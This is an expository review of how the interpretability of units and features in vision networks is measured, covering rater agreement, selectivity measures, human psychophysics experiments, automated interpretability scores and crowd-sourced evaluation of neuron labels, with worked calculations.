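Zimmermann and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement in their 2021 experiment, where people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would excite a unit more. Average kappa was at most 0.40, which the team calls systematic but fairly low agreement. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.40 means agreeing on 70% of trials. People who had seen synthetic images of what excites the unit were relatively inconsistent with one another.

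Some agreement follows from accuracy alone. If two people are each right on 67% of trials, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.12. A higher kappa means they find the same trials easy or make the same mistakes.

The highest agreement was between participants and a rule that ignores the unit. The rule uses a program that predicts where people look in a photograph to choose the copy in which the square hides the less eye-catching region. Participants may have agreed partly because the same things caught their eye, whatever they had learned about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the network has learned to respond to the important parts of a picture.

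### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

Computed measures disagree too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, testing 5,210 hidden units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

For unit 1199 in the sixth layer, 59 of the 60 most activating photographs show monarch butterflies, and the class selectivity index is 0.92. Under a rule from earlier research, a unit is an object detector if over 75% of its top 60 images share a label, so this one qualifies. But 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch butterfly photographs don't activate the unit at all.

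To find a fairer threshold, Gale and colleagues maximised informedness, which is the share of butterflies above the threshold (the hit rate) minus the share of other images above it (the false-alarm rate). The best value for this unit was 0.82.

| Threshold | Hit rate | Share of images above the threshold that aren't butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 5% | 2% |
| Highest informedness | 82–94% | Over 99%, by the paper's count |

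The last figure is so high because other images outnumber butterflies by 580 to 1. With a hit rate of 94%, an informedness of 0.82 implies a false-alarm rate of only 12%, but 12% of the other images is more than 86,000. (By this arithmetic, the share that aren't butterflies is at most about 98.7%, slightly below the paper's count.)

A few images can also produce a high class average. Suppose one of the 100 images in a class gives an activation of 50 and the other 99 give zero. The class average is 0.5. If the average over all other classes is 0.1, the selectivity index is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.67, even though the unit responds to only one image in the class. If the unit has zero activation for every other class, the index is 1.

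The measures also disagree in the real network. Unit 582 in the sixth layer has a selectivity index of 0.93, but only 1% of its 100 most activating images come from a single class. Unit 0 in the seventh layer has an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images is "orangutan". Across units, the share of top images from one class correlated at 0.38 with the selectivity index and at 0.15 with the highest informedness.

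Overlap scores don't settle such disagreements. Among the units that Network Dissection labelled "bus" in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the highest IoU was 0.11. In Gale's test, none of the 100 photographs that most strongly activated the unit with that score came from ImageNet's three bus classes. The two methods used different photographs, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The team also showed people 100 synthesised images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units. Five or six people per unit said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

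| | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units where at least 80% of people saw an object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| In those units, agreement on what it was | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Match with the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Match with the class that has the highest average | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

People's readings were nearly always correct in the output layer, where the right answers are known. In the hidden layers, people mostly agreed with one another about the few units they could read, but their answers seldom matched the photographs. For example, they named dogs for unit 183 in the fifth layer. Its most activating photograph shows a retriever, but the class with the highest average is "monitor". The figures for the fifth layer are imprecise because they come from only about 11 units.

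Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends on how strictly one uses the term. The butterfly unit might reliably detect a wing pattern that many butterfly photographs don't show, and class labels can't be used to test for that. The share of top images from one class indicates what a very high activation probably means, while the hit rate measures how much of the class the unit covers.

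### Thirty people per unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reported a much larger experiment, with over 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine models. As in Borowski and colleagues' study, participants used reference images that activate a unit strongly or weakly to judge which of two new photographs activates it more. Thirty people judged each unit. About 76,000 of the 130,000 responses passed all quality checks.

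With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. The newest models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The task behind the 80% figure was easy because the two new photographs were among those that excite the unit most and least. For two versions of ResNet-50, the team also used photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the units people understood best in the easy task weren't always the ones they understood best in the harder tasks.

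A unit might respond to one subject at its highest activations and to another at slightly lower ones, which would make the harder task unfair. The team argues against this because the activations taper off smoothly, without a separate peak. A smooth taper doesn't rule it out, since two subjects with overlapping activation ranges could also produce one.

### Scoring 60% with nearly uninformative examples

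People who know nothing about a unit should score 50% on this task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it.

Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could work by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right answer.

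In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues measure each score from its own baseline, which puts ResNet-50 about 23 points above baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26, reversing the order. This reversal depends on the correction. Dividing each gain by the room left above the baseline, as kappa does, gives 23/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, almost a tie. The original three-point gap therefore doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

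Elimination is only partly a flaw in the task, because knowing that corn doesn't excite a unit is a small part of knowing its tuning. But people can answer by elimination without being able to label the unit.

### Programs in place of raters

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of the 2023 experiment at $12,000. They had a program do the task instead. It uses another network to measure similarity and chooses the new photograph most similar to one of the strongly activating references. It predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71 for early layers of ResNet-50 and lower for later layers.

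Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, came much closer to the human results with their Machine Interpretability Score. For each new photograph, their program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is D₊ for the photograph that really excites the unit more and D₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

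p = σ( (D₊ − D₋) / 0.16 )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If D₊ is 0.3 and D₋ is −0.1, then p = σ(2.5), or 0.92. The unit's score is the average over 20 such choices. (The paper multiplies by the constant instead of dividing. Since similarities range from −1 to 1, p could then never exceed 0.65, but the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the program presumably divides.)

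The scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole models. The team estimates that the highest achievable correlation for individual units is about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise. They also tested the scores on units that nobody had rated. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random ones, and the low-scoring units harder.

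The score is therefore a good substitute for raters on this task, but it has the same limits as the task. The score is high when the images that excite a unit look alike and differ from the images that don't. The grass unit could get a high score whether it responds to green or to fine texture.

A unit can also score high without having a useful role. The average score in an untrained ResNet-50 was well above chance. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then slowly fell while the network's accuracy improved.

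### What people write and how sure they are

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, choosing ones that mattered for a model's classification of particular images. Participants saw a synthesised image, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active.

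In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the peak scored 100. In the other task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The team measured agreement by using a language model to turn each description into a vector, then averaging the cosine similarity between descriptions of the same feature. They did this for about 300 features per model, with about three descriptions per feature.

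| Model | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

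The agreement figures, from 0.43 to 0.52, are text similarities and can't be read as kappas. Descriptions of different features, such as "a dog's ear" and "a cat's tail", would also be somewhat similar, and the study gives no chance level for agreement. Comparing descriptions of unrelated features would provide one. Without it, the figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging how well people agreed.

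People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both clicks and agreement. Confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with agreement across the six models, which are too few to rule out a real relationship. Still, the DINOv2 result is a good reason not to use confidence in place of accuracy.

The team also used CLIP to score how well each description fits the image regions that activate the feature. They acknowledge that an outside model can't show directly whether a description is right.

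### Cheaper ratings over the whole range of activation

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues against asking raters only whether a label fits a unit's top images, because this doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. In the study, raters see a label and 15 photographs and mark the ones that fit, without being told how strongly each one excites the unit. The researchers then correlate the marks with the unit's activations.

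Having three people check all 50,000 photographs would cost about $600 per label. The team estimated that testing 1,000 labels with ordinary random samples would cost $108,000, but their method tested them for $720. Most of the saving came from choosing photographs that were likely to be informative, based on the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the label fits. They weighted the results to correct for this choice. The rest came from a better way of combining ratings that accounts for the raters' error rate.

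In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of photographs and two raters both mark it as present in one of them. If their errors are independent, the probability that it really is there is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

When both raters say "yes", they are wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If SigLIP's estimate of the probability that "yes" is correct were already 50%, the two ratings would raise it to 98%.

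Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because kappa depends on how common the concept is. The same raters would agree on 77% of photographs however common the concept is, but their kappa would be 0.05 for a concept in 1% of the photographs and 0.55 for a concept in half of them.

The study compared five labelling methods on 200 units from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear explanations, limited here to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation, 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16, and the other three methods, including MAIA, about 0.12. The best method's labels therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation in activation, though rating errors probably lowered all the scores.

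The ranking from human ratings was nearly the same as in a fully automatic test with SigLIP. SigLIP also helped combine the human ratings, which weakens this agreement as support for automatic testing. When the team combined the ratings without SigLIP's predictions, linear explanations still came first in both networks.

### Does a valid label need agreement?

There is a strong case for requiring agreement when people choose labels by eye, because if one person calls a unit "fur" and another calls it "dog" after seeing the same images, the label depends on who looked. Disagreement also limits how accurate one person's ratings can be. If two people's ratings of the same units correlate at 0.36 and their errors are independent, neither person's ratings can correlate with the truth above √0.36, or 0.6.

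Averaging over many people can compensate for low agreement between individual raters. If individual ratings have a correlation of only 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 30 ratings a reliability of (30 × 0.2)/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or 0.88. Low agreement between pairs of raters is therefore not a reason to dismiss a study with 30 raters per unit.

Agreement arguably shouldn't be a requirement, because people may use different words for the same thing, such as "snout" and "muzzle", or have no word for what a unit responds to. Few people shown the top images of a high-low frequency detector would think to describe a change from fine to coarse detail. Computed labels may not need raters at all. When Chouman and colleagues used selectivity to find filters that push a network's answer towards "dog", their success didn't depend on whether anyone could recognise those filters from pictures.

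Agreement is necessary if a label is supposed to describe something any careful observer would see in the images, but a label can be true without it. A computed label can be valid if the calculation is repeatable and the label predicts the results of new interventions.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Suppose a hundred people look at the grass unit's top photographs and choose between "detects green" and "detects fine texture". They might all choose "green" because colour is easier to notice. They would all be wrong if turning the grass brown left the activation unchanged. Adding more raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same misleading photographs. Agreement would be more informative if raters saw different photographs, such as ones from another collection or recoloured copies.

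Raters also don't see how a unit affects the output, so their answers, like a synthesised image, can't show which class scores it raises or lowers. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered to the classification, but asked people only where the features were active and what they represented.

The data from the 2023 experiment are public, so researchers could use its 767 units to test whether human ratings are a guide to causal roles. People would label each unit, and researchers would then ablate it to see whether the label predicted the damage, as suggested above for sparse autoencoder features. If the labels predicted the damage no better for the units that people understood best than for the others, a high rating would be a poor reason to trust a label about a unit's causal role.
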